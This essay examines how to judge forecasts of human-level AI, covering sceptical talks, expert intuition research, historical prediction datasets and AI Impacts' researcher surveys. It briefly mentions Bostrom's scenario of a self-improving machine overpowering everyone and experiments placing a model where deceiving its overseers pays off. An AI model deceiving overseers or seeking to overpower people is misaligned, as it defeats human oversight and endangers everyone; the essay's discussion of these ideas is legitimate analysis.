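Some denials have held for a long time. In 1775 the Paris Academy of Sciences announced that it would no longer examine designs for perpetual-motion machines, and no working machine has appeared in the 250 years since. Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), the text of a talk by the web developer Maciej Cegłowski, opens with another example. Before the first atomic test in 1945, physicists asked whether the explosion might set the atmosphere on fire, since fusing two nitrogen nuclei releases a great deal of energy. They calculated whether the reaction could sustain itself and correctly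 concluded that the margin of safety was satisfactory. Even Rutherford's remark has held in its narrow form, since 93 years later no power station gets its energy by firing a beam of protons at atoms.

Each of these denials rested on a specific reason that applied to every case it ruled out. Conservation of energy rules out every perpetual-motion machine, even designs nobody has thought of yet. Rutherford had a good argument about proton beams, but he extended it to neutrons, where it didn't apply. So a listener can ask whether a doubter's reason rules out every possible approach or only the few the doubter has examined. As Cegłowski says of the 1945 calculation, physicists could be confident because the laws of nuclear reactions were fairly simple and well understood. Nobody has such laws for intelligence, which should make both believers and doubters less sure.

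### Hawking's cat

Cegłowski's talk is one of the best-known sceptical essays about AI, and Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (2026) still recommended it this June. He objects to the argument, which he takes from Nick Bostrom's book, that a machine would rapidly improve itself and then overpower everyone. He doesn't deny that people can build machine intelligence. He readily accepts that minds arise from ordinary physics, and he sees no reason to think that human intelligence is near the upper limit. Some of his objections are incredulity expressed as a joke, while others are claims that anyone can check.

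Bostrom argues that a very intelligent machine could have a very simple goal, such as making paperclips. Cegłowski doesn't "buy this argument at all". He thinks that complex minds probably have complex motives, and that the machine would be more likely to write poems about paperclips than to turn people into them. His evidence is the minds he knows of, all of which evolved on one planet. Turing described people using the same kind of induction when they judge what machines can do from the machines they have seen.

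His animal stories carry a little more weight, because they are real counterexamples to the claim that the cleverer side always gets its way. Stephen Hawking couldn't have talked his cat into a carrier, and in the 1930s Australian soldiers with machine guns failed to wipe out the emus. But the stories don't show that the cleverer side usually fails. Most owners do get their cats to the vet, and hunters soon killed tens of thousands of emus under a bounty scheme.

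Elsewhere in the talk, as posted on Idle Words, he says that AI's successes in 2016 came from training fairly simple neural networks on huge amounts of data. He argues that a trained network had no part it could keep adjusting to make itself smarter, so the only way to improve it was to train it again on more data. He compares self-improvement to a surgeon trying to become a better surgeon by operating on his own brain.

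Cegłowski was largely right about the networks, but his conclusion has held up poorly because he overlooked another way for AI to improve AI. AI systems now write code and run experiments for the next system, which they can do without modifying themselves. Anthropic's figure of 26% of its research and development, whatever its faults, measures this sort of work.

Two more of his claims are worth checking:

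- Cleverer animals take longer to grow up, so an AI might need decades of childhood among people. Companies in fact train language models in months, on text that people have already written, and then copy the result. The argument keeps some force for skills that a machine can learn only by trying things in the physical world.
- If you stranded Intel's best chip designers on a desert island, they would need centuries to make a microchip, because much of what we call intelligence lies in tools, institutions and other people. That is a good reason to doubt that a clever program could do much if cut off from the economy. AI companies connect theirs to it.

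Maciej Cegłowski's "argument from Slavic pessimism" mostly supports the people he is arguing against. He says people can't even build a secure webcam, so they certainly can't give a superintelligence safe values on the first try. Bostrom would agree, and would see this as a reason to worry about superintelligence.

Cegłowski also calls AI risk string theory for programmers, "completely inaccessible to experiment given our current technology". Boing Boing quotes this line only up to "experiment", so a claim about the technology of 2016 reads as a permanent one. Researchers can now put a model in a situation where deceiving its overseers would be to its advantage, and observe what it does.

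### Visitors in robes

In the rest of the talk, Cegłowski takes what he calls the outside view. He imagines that people in robes come to your door and persuade you, with an argument you can't fault, that a UFO is on its way. He thinks you should still suspect a cult. Belief in superintelligence looks similar to him, with its promise of immortality, its urgent mission, its appeals for money and a god that you build yourself.

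How the believers look can't settle whether they are right, but Cegłowski has a respectable underlying argument, which he draws from Scott Alexander's account of reading crank histories. Each history convinced Alexander until he read the next, even though they contradicted each other. If you would be convinced by 90% of true arguments and 90% of clever false ones, being convinced is no evidence that an argument is true. Accepting an argument because you can't see what's wrong with it has the same hidden step as incredulity, since it assumes that you would have noticed a mistake if there were one.

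Someone who knows she can't check a strange conclusion has reason to discount it. This advice is less useful to people who can check, and it favours whatever they already believe. Physicists who followed it strictly in 1934 would have ignored Leo Szilard, who filed a patent on the nuclear chain reaction that year.

### Newton and the iPhone

The roboticist Rodney Brooks worries about a different failure. In *The Seven Deadly Sins of Predicting the Future of AI*, Brooks (2017) described the talk about AI as hysteria. In the version adapted for MIT Technology Review, *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions*, he imagines handing an iPhone to Isaac Newton. The phone plays music, shows Newton his own annotated *Principia* and lights up a dark chapel. Newton would not know how it works, so he would not know its limits. He might not guess that it needs recharging, and he might wonder whether it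 could also turn lead into gold.

Brooks thinks that people talk about future AI with no idea how to build it or what its properties will be, and that in argument it soon becomes "powerful without limit". When he expresses doubt, people tell him that he doesn't understand how powerful AGI will be, and he replies that this isn't an argument. He is right, because a claim that no observation could count against is no use in a forecast. The same objection applies to anyone who says that a superintelligence would find a way round any obstacle.

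Newton's ignorance would lead him to underestimate the phone as well as overestimate it, though. He might think the phone could do alchemy, but he probably wouldn't guess that he could use it to talk to someone in China. Not knowing a machine's limits justifies wide error bars but not low expectations. Brooks comes close to treating ignorance as grounds for low expectations when he argues from the fact that "we have no real idea yet how to build one". By the earlier calculation, that fact is good evidence against AGI within two years but poor evidence against it within thirty.

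Brooks's arguments are strongest when they rest on things people can count. A news story had claimed that robots would cut the number of American grounds and maintenance workers from a million to 50,000 in ten to twenty years. Brooks asked how many robots were doing those jobs and how many realistic demonstrations there had been, and the answer to both was zero. Replacing 950,000 workers takes factories, products and years of sales, all of which would be visible in advance. When the remaining steps are manufacturing, the absence of these signs is strong evidence that the change is not close. It is weaker evidence when the remaining step is a new idea, because an idea can come to someone without visible warning.

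Brooks also wrote that a program able to label a photograph "people playing Frisbee in a park" had no chance of answering whether a person can eat a Frisbee. That was true of the programs he was describing, but chatbots that accept photographs now answer such questions easily. His warning that people wrongly credit a machine with all the abilities of a person who can do the same task still holds. But a reader who took the Frisbee questions as a lasting limit on machines would have generalized from too few cases, like the English children who, in Turing's example, decide that everybody speaks English.

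### Incredulity as an accusation

People can also avoid answering an objection by dismissing it as incredulity. Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, compares people who dismiss the risks of AI to people who deny climate change. He lists eight of Cegłowski's arguments by name, says they are too weak to be worth describing, and refers readers to replies by others. One of the eight is that "intelligence" is a vague term and nobody knows whether it is a quantity that a machine could keep increasing. Chalmers took a very similar objection seriously enough to restate his whole argument without using the word "intelligence".

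Yampolskiy also writes that an intelligent person can hardly study the best work on AI risk and remain unconvinced. He attributes disagreement partly to ignorance of the literature and financial interest. Some doubters don't know the literature, and AI companies do have an interest in playing down the risks. But these explanations don't account for every doubter, and a researcher who works on AI safety for a living has interests too.

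He replies to those who think superintelligence impossible that even the tiniest probability, multiplied by the infinite value of the universe, counts against them. This gives the stakes the same magical quality that Brooks describes in claims about the machine. If the loss is infinite, any precaution is worthwhile at any probability above zero, so no argument about feasibility, however good, could make a difference.

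He responds better to the objection that nobody can see a path from current AI to AGI. He grants that this may be true and adds that the systems of 2021 didn't seem to be hitting limits as they grew, which others can check. It is fair to ask a doubter for something equally checkable: what she would expect to see first if she were wrong. Brooks, for example, could say working robots on lawns. A doubter who can't name anything may still be right, but she has given other people no reason to agree with her.

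### Easy to picture

The opposite error is to believe something because it is easy to imagine. *AI machines taking over the world?*, an article on Mind Matters, a website that defends human exceptionalism, notes that people laugh at the man with a sign saying that the end is near but listen when Stephen Hawking or Elon Musk warns about AI. It suggests that theirs is "a cool apocalypse". This doesn't show that the warnings are false, but psychologists have good evidence that imagining an event makes it seem more likely.

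In 1982 Tversky and Kahneman asked professional forecasters for the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group for the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* relations would be suspended. The second group's estimate was more than three times as high, although two events together can't be more likely than one of them alone. The invasion made the break in relations easier to picture. A detailed account of an AI takeover can have the same effect on readers, and so can a detailed account of AI progress stalling and working life returning to normal.

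Szilard himself had read a vivid story of this kind in 1932, H. G. Wells's 1914 novel *The World Set Free*, in which atomic bombs destroy the world's major cities in a war set in 1956. It made a great impression on him, but he regarded it as fiction and didn't wonder whether such things could happen. He began to take the possibility seriously only once he had a mechanism in mind. The novel was useful then, because he already knew from it what a chain reaction might lead to. He assigned his patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret.

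## When an expert's intuition deserves trust

Ernest Rutherford and Wilbur Wright knew their subjects as well as anyone alive, but both were badly wrong about what would soon happen in them. Forecasters of machine intelligence can still hardly avoid informed intuition, which is judgement based on relevant experience rather than an explicit model. Even a forecaster who extends a graph of computer speeds has to judge how fast a computer needs to be for machine intelligence. Psychologists know a fair amount about when to trust such judgement.

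### What experience has to supply

Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career showing how intuition fails, while Gary Klein studied firefighters and others whose intuition is superb. They wrote a paper together expecting to disagree, and found that they mostly agreed. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) gives two conditions for skilled intuition. The situation must contain reliable clues to what is going on, and the person must have had enough opportunity to learn them.

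Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit met both conditions. They could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood tests came back positive, though at first they couldn't explain how. Researchers went through particular cases with them and found a set of clues, some of which weren't in the medical literature. Kahneman's own early work met neither condition. As a young army psychologist in Israel, he assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell who would do well. He stayed just as confident after figures from the officer school showed that his assessments were almost worthless.

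Kahneman and Klein adopt Herbert Simon's definition of intuition as "nothing more and nothing less than recognition". Someone who has never met a similar case has nothing to recognise, but an answer may still come to mind and feel no different from a skilled one, so confidence is a poor guide to whether an intuition is sound. Feedback can also mislead. An early twentieth-century doctor checked his hunches about which patients would get typhoid by feeling their tongues. He didn't wash his hands between patients, so he made his hunches come true by spreading the infection.

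Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, argued that researchers had paid too little attention to the task and too much to the expert. He found that livestock judges, test pilots and astronomers performed well, while stockbrokers, court judges and intelligence analysts performed poorly. Nurses, doctors and auditors were in both groups. An auditor, for example, may be good at checking unpaid invoices but bad at noticing fraud. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and think it is normal among professionals. It is a reason not to rely on reputation, which tends to attach to the person rather than to particular tasks.

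### The next system and the end point

In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) checked forecasts of human-level AI against Shanteau's list of the features that help or hinder experts. The only feature they found clearly in the forecasters' favour was that everybody expects some errors. But AI researchers' judgements about the next system they will train do much better on the same list.

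| What helps an expert | The next system | Machine intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| The subject holds still | No, methods change within months | No |
| It concerns things, not behaviour | Mostly chips, data and test scores | Partly, but also what companies and governments do |
| Experts agree on what they are looking at | Largely | No agreed definition |
| The problem is predictable | Partly | Unknown |
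| People expect some errors | Yes | Yes |
| The task repeats | Yes, several times a year | No |
| Feedback comes quickly | Yes, in weeks or months | No |
| Objective analysis is possible | Yes, though tests have flaws | Very little |
| The problem breaks into parts | Yes | Only if someone knows the parts |
| Decision aids exist | Yes, such as trends from smaller models | Rough models only |

Feedback makes the largest difference to whether an expert's intuition deserves trust. An engineer who guesses how much a model will gain from more data can train it and find out, and over a few years she makes hundreds of such guesses. People who guess when machine intelligence will arrive have so far received feedback only when their predicted date passed without it.

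Experts' intuition can fail even about the near future. In a 2018 essay for Cato Unbound, the economist David Friedman recalls that before the program AlphaGo beat the world's best Go players, most people in the field thought such a program was at least five to ten years away. They had clues to judge from and practice in using them, but a new method made the old clues unreliable.

A researcher's skill with the next system can lend undue authority to her guess about the end point, and she can't feel where that skill runs out. Weather forecasters predict temperature well but hail less well, and Philip Tetlock's political experts were no better than newspaper readers at long-range forecasts. Kahneman and Klein conclude from Tetlock's study that long-term political forecasting is impossible. AI has steadier trends than politics, so long-term forecasting may be less hopeless there.

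The two kinds of judgement would also merge if machine intelligence were only a system or two away, because the people building it might then recognise what was missing. But they would first have to know that they were that close, which is itself in dispute.

### Ninety-five dates

Armstrong and Sotala also looked at how well people had predicted AI in practice. On behalf of the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter had searched the literature and collected 257 predictions about AI from 1950 onwards. Of these, 95 gave a date for AI with abilities comparable to a human's.

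Armstrong reduced each prediction to a single year. He took the midpoint of a range, or the year to which someone gave a 50% chance. For a group of experts, he used the median expert. If someone gave a date only for superintelligence, or only for something short of human level, he used that date without adjusting it. These rules leave room for judgement. As AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* notes, they might place "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" fifty years apart, though the speakers probably meant much the same.

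The predicted dates for machine intelligence varied widely. Gaps of fifty years between predictions were common, and even without the predictions beyond 2100 the standard deviation was 26 years. The one pattern was a cluster of predictions 16 to 25 years ahead, which included 21 of the 62 expert predictions (34%) and 13 of the 33 from non-experts (39%). Fifteen predictions whose dates had already passed looked similar. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that expertise added nothing to the predictions.

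That conclusion rested on a spreadsheet error. Grace (2016) noticed in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that the published data had no column for whether a person was an expert. The two researchers had apparently used the column for how each person reached the prediction, where 62 entries read "expert authority". That label covered experts who gave no reasons and non-experts who relied on experts. Experts who offered an argument went into the other group. Rodney Brooks, I. J. Good and Ray Kurzweil were in both groups, which helps to explain why the groups agreed.

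Armstrong then divided the predictions again, by what people did for a living.

| Group | Predicted AI in 10–25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

The groups do differ, although the numbers are small. AI Impacts cleaned up the data, cutting the 95 predictions to 65. Among those made since 2000, the median predicted date was 2033 for 13 AGI researchers and 2051 for 16 other AI researchers. This might mean that people who work on AGI know something, but it might equally mean that people who expect AGI soon choose to work on it. The public record also overrepresents people with something exciting to announce. Researchers who volunteered a prediction gave dates roughly a decade earlier than similar people who answered surveys.

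In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, a post with the same title as Grace's, Sotala (2016) took responsibility for the mistake but defended the broader conclusion, arguing that experts still disagreed widely, many of their predictions had failed, and the task still lacked the conditions for expertise. That defence seems right because, however we define an expert, if two experts' predictions are fifty years apart, at least one is off by 25 years or more.

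AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* explains a subtler fault in the comparison with failed predictions. Suppose that in 1980, 1990 and 2000 equal numbers of people predicted AI in 10, 20 and 30 years. By 2011, all the predictions from 1980 have failed, along with the 10- and 20-year predictions from 1990 and the 10-year predictions from 2000. Half of the failures are then ten-year predictions and only a sixth are thirty-year ones, even though the mix of predictions was the same each time. Failed predictions should therefore have shorter timelines, on average, than the rest. If their timelines are similar, newer predictions probably differ from older ones.

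Comparing old predictions directly with new ones avoids this problem. The timelines in predictions from before and after 2000 look similar. The six predictions from before 1980 were all shorter than the overall median of 30 years, which would happen by chance only $0.5^6$, or about 1.6%, of the time. But six public enthusiasts are a poor sample of the field. Donald Michie's survey of 63 researchers in the 1970s gave a median of fifty years, though it offered no option between twenty and fifty.

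A cynic can easily explain the cluster around twenty years. It is close enough to make the work sound important and far enough off that nobody will hold the speaker to it. There is also an innocent explanation. If AI has the same chance of arriving in every year, at a rate of 3%, the probability that it arrives within $t$ years is

$$P(t) = 1 - e^{-0.03t},$$

which reaches one half at about 23 years. If ten years pass and nothing happens, the halfway point is still 23 years ahead. Someone could therefore have given the same answer in 1960 and 2010 without cheating. She would, however, have to think that fifty years of research had taught her nothing about the date, and that is not much of a compliment to her expertise.

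Another cynical idea has done worse. Kevin Kelly, an editor at *Wired*, proposed the Maes-Garreau law, which holds that people predict wonderful technologies for just before their own deaths. According to AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law*, Pattie Maes had compared predictions of mind uploading with the dates when the predictors would turn seventy, and found that they matched, but nobody kept the data. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate life expectancy for 55 of the AI predictions, and only 12 fell within five years of the predictor's expected death. In AI Impacts' data, the correlation between a person's age and the predicted wait was −0.017. If people were aiming at their own lifetimes, the old would have predicted much shorter waits than the young. (Uploading might save someone from death more directly than human-level AI would, so Maes could still have been right about uploading.)

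### What forecasters knew and what they felt

Counting predicted dates gives a careful argument the same weight as a passing remark. In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) instead asked how a few famous predictions would have looked to a sensible reader at the time.

In 1955 John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon proposed the summer project at Dartmouth College that gave artificial intelligence its name. Ten men would spend two months trying to make machines use language, form concepts and improve themselves. The organisers expected a "significant advance" on at least one of these problems. They knew computers as well as anyone, since Rochester had designed an IBM machine and Shannon had founded information theory. They also argued well, dividing intelligence into parts, offering simple models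 of some of them and pointing to earlier successes.

The underlying intuition was that what people find easy would be easy for machines. Computers already did calculations that only very clever people could do, so ordinary English didn't look much harder. Rochester's IBM 701 had 73,728 bits of memory, or about nine kilobytes. Expecting intelligence from such machines meant assuming that most of what the brain does is unnecessary for intelligence.

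Armstrong and colleagues call the Dartmouth proposal's predictions very wrong, which is a little harsh. The organisers promised only an advance, and Simon and Allen Newell did bring a program to Dartmouth that proved theorems in logic. But it took well over sixty years to build machines that are good at using language.

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher with no background in AI, ridiculed the whole field in *Alchemy and AI*, a paper he wrote for RAND in 1965. He knew the field's published results, though, and had noticed that early successes kept leading to grand claims and then to unexpected difficulties. He argued that language is ambiguous without its context, and that people recognise things by unconscious processes unlike a computer's. Armstrong and colleagues find these criticisms astonishingly good. A sensible reader in 1965 would still have had good reason to trust the AI experts over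 Dreyfus, though this would have been a mistake.

Dreyfus then went further than his argument allowed, suggesting that computers might be near their limit and that people should think about non-digital machines. He had shown that the methods of 1965 would run into trouble, but he only felt that no others would do better. Digital computers now hold long conversations full of ambiguous sentences. People remember Dreyfus because so much of what he wrote came true, so his case is no reason to trust outsiders in general.

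Kurzweil, an inventor who had built systems for recognising text and speech, made many predictions for 2009 in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). Armstrong and colleagues divided them into 172 statements and had nine volunteers judge them, allowing until 2011 for each to come true. The volunteers rated 42% true or weakly true and 46% false or weakly false, and couldn't classify the rest. Armstrong and colleagues think 42% is impressive for predictions this specific, although nobody scored another forecaster for comparison.

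Kurzweil was an expert in computing, and he argued that its exponential trends would continue. He had to use his judgement to predict how those trends would change daily life. He also claimed that a single law of acceleration governed both technology and the evolution of life, though he had no special knowledge of the latter. Assessments he commissioned of his own forecasts gave him scores of 102 out of 108 and 127 out of 147. He had feedback, which most AI forecasters lack, but apparently learned little from it, so his extrapolations of computing trends deserve more trust than his intuition.

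Simon's intuition about AI should have been as good as anyone's, because he had helped to write some of the first AI programs and studied expert judgement for a living. In a 1957 lecture written with Newell, he said there were already machines "that think, that learn, and that create". Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) remarks on how much the two men expected within about ten years. They thought a computer would be world chess champion by then, but that took forty years.

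Herbert Simon's forecast that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years is usually dated to his 1965 book, *The shape of automation for men and management*. *This week in The History of AI* traces it to another of his books, *The New Science of Management Decision*. By either account, the deadline passed in the 1980s.

Simon knew that his programs worked, and he reasoned carefully about how people and machines would divide the work between them. Langlois (2002), in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, credits a 1960 essay by Simon with describing the machine-aided economy of the late twentieth century. But Simon's twenty-year forecast rested only on a feeling about the pace of research. He defined intuition as recognition, and in 1965 nobody had watched a field go from its first programs to human ability, so he had no earlier case to recognise.

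Simon kept his economics separate from his AI forecasts. In a letter to *The New York Review of Books*, Simon (1966) called automation a "bogeyman" and said that the world's economic problems were problems of scarcity. He expected people to have an average of $14,000 a year to spend in 1986 and $28,000 in 2006, which implies growth of about 3.5% a year. That rate is strangely ordinary for someone who thought machines would soon be able to do everything. He had decades of data on growth, but AI was a new and exciting subject only about ten years old.

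### Foreseeing arrival without a date

Eliezer Yudkowsky instead concludes from failures like Simon's that people can foresee that AGI will come, but not when. Predicting that it will come takes only a few facts: brains show that the problem has a solution, people keep working on it, and they make progress. Predicting the date takes many more. Someone who predicts it from computing power has to know how fast computers will improve, how fast people will learn to build minds, and how much computing power it takes to build one at a given level of knowledge, and there is a reliable graph only for the first.

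His example is Hans Moravec's 1988 book *Mind Children*. Moravec estimated from the workings of the retina that a brain does about $10^{13}$ operations a second, and projected that supercomputers would reach that speed by about 2010. They reached it sooner, but AGI did not arrive with them. People also believed that flight and nuclear energy were achievable long before anyone could say when they would arrive.

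Armstrong and colleagues distinguish between grind and insight. Grind means applying effort and money along a known path, and managers can often predict how long that takes. Insight means finding an idea that nobody has had yet. The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, has been open for more than 160 years, and mathematicians seldom try to predict when someone will prove it. Anyone who uses a hardware trend to predict when AI will arrive is assuming that the remaining work is grind.

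Friedman doubts even that machine intelligence will eventually arrive. The law professor Ryan Calo had put AI that approximates all of human thought "somewhere between a century and infinity away". Friedman replied that he expected computers as powerful as a brain within a few decades, but that the program could come next week, next century or never. He is right that Calo had no grounds for ruling out the next hundred years. "Never" is harder to defend, given that brains exist, unless people stop trying or something stops them.

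A better reply to Yudkowsky is that someone who can't name a year still has probabilities. With the constant 3% rate used above, AGI has a 95% chance of arriving within a century, but the middle 80% of the forecast runs from 3.5 years to 77. A person with that forecast has no idea, in the everyday sense, when AGI will come, yet she gives it a 26% chance within ten years, and a government could plan around that. People often say "nobody knows when" as a polite way of saying "not soon", which is also a forecast and needs defending like any other.

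### The same experience, different hunches

Bloomberg Law's *There's a Better Way to Predict Where AI Is Headed* (2025) contrasts Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind with the sceptic Yann LeCun. Altman thinks AI will exceed human intelligence by 2030. Hassabis describes AI's effects without giving a date, saying its rise will be ten times bigger and ten times faster than the Industrial Revolution.

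LeCun can't be short of relevant experience. He shared the 2018 Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who now warn of an intelligence explosion. He accepts that machines will one day surpass people, but in September 2026 the French outlet Alliancy reported that he still saw no viable path there through language models. He argues that text contains too little of the world. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and if the eyes send the brain two million bytes a second, that comes to

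$$16{,}000 \times 3{,}600 \times 2 \times 10^{6} \approx 1.2 \times 10^{14} \text{ bytes},$$

or roughly as much as all the text used to train a large language model. The sum is checkable, which is to his credit, but it proves less than he wants. Much of what the eye sends is repetition, and children born blind grow up intelligent. He also has an interest in the answer, having left Meta to start a company that builds the alternative he recommends.

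Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later led the AI work on Tesla's self-driving cars, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that AGI was about a decade away. He listed what AI still lacked, such as the ability to learn on the job and remember what it learned. He acknowledged that his estimate was a feeling, formed over some fifteen years of watching other people's predictions.

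Some of that feeling comes from feedback he got at Tesla, where he learned that going from 90% reliability to 99% takes about as much work as going from 99% to 99.9%. He recalled that the company gained two or three of these "nines" in about five years. This is good evidence about products that mustn't fail, but weaker evidence about research, where one success in ten may be enough. At the time of the interview he was running an education company, so he had no frontier model to sell, though his business depended on people still wanting to learn. Within months he reported that AI agents had gone from writing about a fifth of his code to writing most of it. Events can correct his view of the next system within months, but they can't yet correct his forecast for the decade.

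Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, see unreleased systems that LeCun and outside forecasters don't. Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that AI's improvement of itself "is starting to happen across the industry". This comes close to meeting Kahneman and Klein's conditions because it is a judgement about work going on around him. His 2024 statement that powerful AI could come as early as 2026, or take much longer, was about the end point, and he gave no probability.

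In October 2025 Pachocki said that superintelligence might be less than a decade away. He and Altman also set OpenAI the goals of building an AI "research intern" by September 2026 and a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI announced this September that, by its own measurements, it had reached the intern stage. Unlike the typhoid doctor, an engineer may properly make her own forecast come true, but someone else should judge whether it has.

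Both men's companies need investors who believe in rapid progress. Amodei's essay also asks the industry to slow down, which seems unlikely to attract those investors, though a skeptic could suspect him of wanting rules that would hold back his rivals. Almost any forecast can be made to fit some motive, so a person's interests are mainly useful for deciding which of his claims to check first.

The dates are closer together than the arguments suggest. Karpathy's and Pachocki's decades both end in 2035. These researchers disagree about how much insight is still missing. Amodei and Pachocki expect that most of what remains is long, routine work, Karpathy sees several hard but solvable problems, and LeCun thinks the central idea in today's systems is wrong. If LeCun is right, language models should keep failing at things a small child learns by looking and touching, however much companies spend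 on the models.

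## What surveys of AI researchers measure

A survey combines the answers of many researchers, so a reader doesn't have to choose between experts like LeCun and Amodei. Katja Grace and her colleagues at AI Impacts have run four such surveys. Their best-known result is the year by which the combined forecast gives HLMI an even chance of being feasible. That year depends on whom they ask, how they word the question and how they average the researchers' hunches, and some of these decisions move it by decades.

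### Who gets an invitation

Grace's team writes to everyone it can reach who published in the previous year at certain leading conferences and journals, rather than picking experts. For the 2023 survey, the team collected about 21,800 names from six of these venues, found working email addresses for 18,459 people and received 2,778 responses, or 15%. It first offered $50 to a small group, and so many more of those people answered that it extended the offer to everyone.

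In December 2024 they asked again, and in September 2026 they published the results as AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to Portfolio, they sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 responses, about 10%. They then removed people they had invited by mistake, which left 1,580 to analyse. (The AI Impacts website describes this as the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, though its own 2023 survey had 2,778 respondents.)

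In these surveys, an expert is someone who has recently published a paper at a good venue. In 2023, the median respondent had spent five years in the area of AI they knew best. That experience helps respondents judge the next system more than it helps them predict when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will arrive.

### Two ways to ask for the same curve

The team asks for each forecast in one of two formats, chosen at random. Half the respondents get fixed probabilities and say in how many years HLMI will have a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of being feasible. The other half get fixed years and give the probability that it will be feasible within 10, 20 and 40 years. (Most other questions use 50 years instead of 40. The difference began as a mistake in an earlier survey, and the team has kept it so that the results stay comparable.)

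People answering in either format give three points on the same curve, so the two formats should produce about the same forecast. In 2023, the forecast reached a 50% chance of HLMI at 17 years among people who named years, and at 34 years among people who named probabilities. A 50% chance within 17 years implies at least a 50% chance within 20, yet the people asked about 20 years gave less than 50% on average.

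Respondents were randomly assigned a format, so the format itself must account for nearly all of the gap, though nobody knows how. Perhaps naming a year makes researchers think about how HLMI might arrive, while giving a probability for "the next ten years" makes them think about how much could go wrong in that time. Grace and colleagues don't know which format is more accurate, so they weight the two equally. The combined answer for 2023 was 24 years, or 2047.

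Ezra Karger and colleagues found a far larger framing effect in 2023, when they asked college graduates for the chance that AI causes human extinction. Some first saw examples of rare events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and gave answers nearly a million times lower. Grace replies that researchers have seen this only once, and that someone who means 0.0001% but feels they must enter a whole number would enter 0% or 1%, not 5%. That seems right for her respondents, most of whom use probabilities at work. But their answers shifted by 17 years when the team reversed a question, so training in probability evidently doesn't protect people from framing effects.

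### From many curves to one date

Three points aren't a full forecast, so the team draws a curve through each person's points. It uses the gamma distribution, which gives the probability that HLMI is feasible within $t$ years as

$$F(t) = \frac{1}{\Gamma(k)\,\theta^{k}} \int_0^t x^{k-1} e^{-x/\theta}\,dx.$$

The number $\theta$ stretches or shrinks the curve in time, $k$ sets its shape, and the constant $\Gamma(k)$ makes the total probability equal 1. When $k = 1$, the chance of arrival is the same every year. Someone who answers 3, 20 and 66 years for the three probabilities fits this case almost exactly, with a chance of about 3.4% a year. Most people's answers fit less closely. A curve with two adjustable numbers can't match every set of three answers, so the computer finds the closest curve, which differs somewhat from what the person said.

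The team then averages the curves. For each year it takes the mean of everyone's probabilities, and it reports the year in which that mean reaches 50%. This can be some way from the typical respondent's own date. Take three people who each expect the same chance every year, and who put even odds at 15, 20 and 200 years:

| Way of combining them | Even odds after |
|---|---|
| The middle person's date | 20 years |
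| Average the curves, then read off the date | 30 years |
| Average the three dates | 78 years |

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the report on the first survey, gives a median answer in 2016 of 100 years until full automation of labour and a combined forecast of about 120 years. There is a case for using either figure.

In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) reanalysed the 2023 answers and pointed out that both the curve-fitting and the averaging rest on judgement calls. He preferred to show the spread of responses. Combining the questions about tasks and occupations, he found that the median expert gave full automation a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. A quarter of the experts gave full automation by 2048 a chance of 1% or less, and a quarter gave it 60% or more.

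An averaged curve doesn't show that spread. In the 2023 survey, the average forecast was a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027. That could mean that every respondent thought it 10% likely, or that a tenth were sure of it and the rest ruled it out. Many respondents don't seem to know how far apart they are. When the team asked how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about the date, 44% said "Not much" and 10% said "A lot".

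Grace and colleagues also plot a band of uncertainty around the average forecast, and it narrowed between 2022 and 2023. They warn that this happened because more people answered, not because the forecasts had moved closer together. The band shows only how precisely the survey measured average opinion, so a narrower band doesn't mean that anyone knows the date more precisely.

### How the date has moved

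| Survey | Answers analysed | Even odds of HLMI | Even odds of full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | about 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 or 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

(The team first reported 2059 for the 2022 survey. Small changes to its code and to how it cleaned the data later made this 2060.)

In 2016 the combined forecast put HLMI 45 years away, and by the end of 2024 that had fallen to 18 years. Eight years of the 27-year drop are time that passed, and the other 19 reflect a change in researchers' views. Nearly all of that change came after 2022, since the forecast date moved by only a year or two between 2016 and 2022.

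The largest shift, 13 years, came between the surveys of 2022 and 2023, which were only fourteen months apart. OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 in that time, so researchers had good reason to revise their forecasts. Oddly, though, their forecasts for particular tasks hardly moved. Both surveys asked about 32 tasks, such as folding laundry and writing a hit song, and the expected date moved one year earlier on average, although it moved later for 11 of them.

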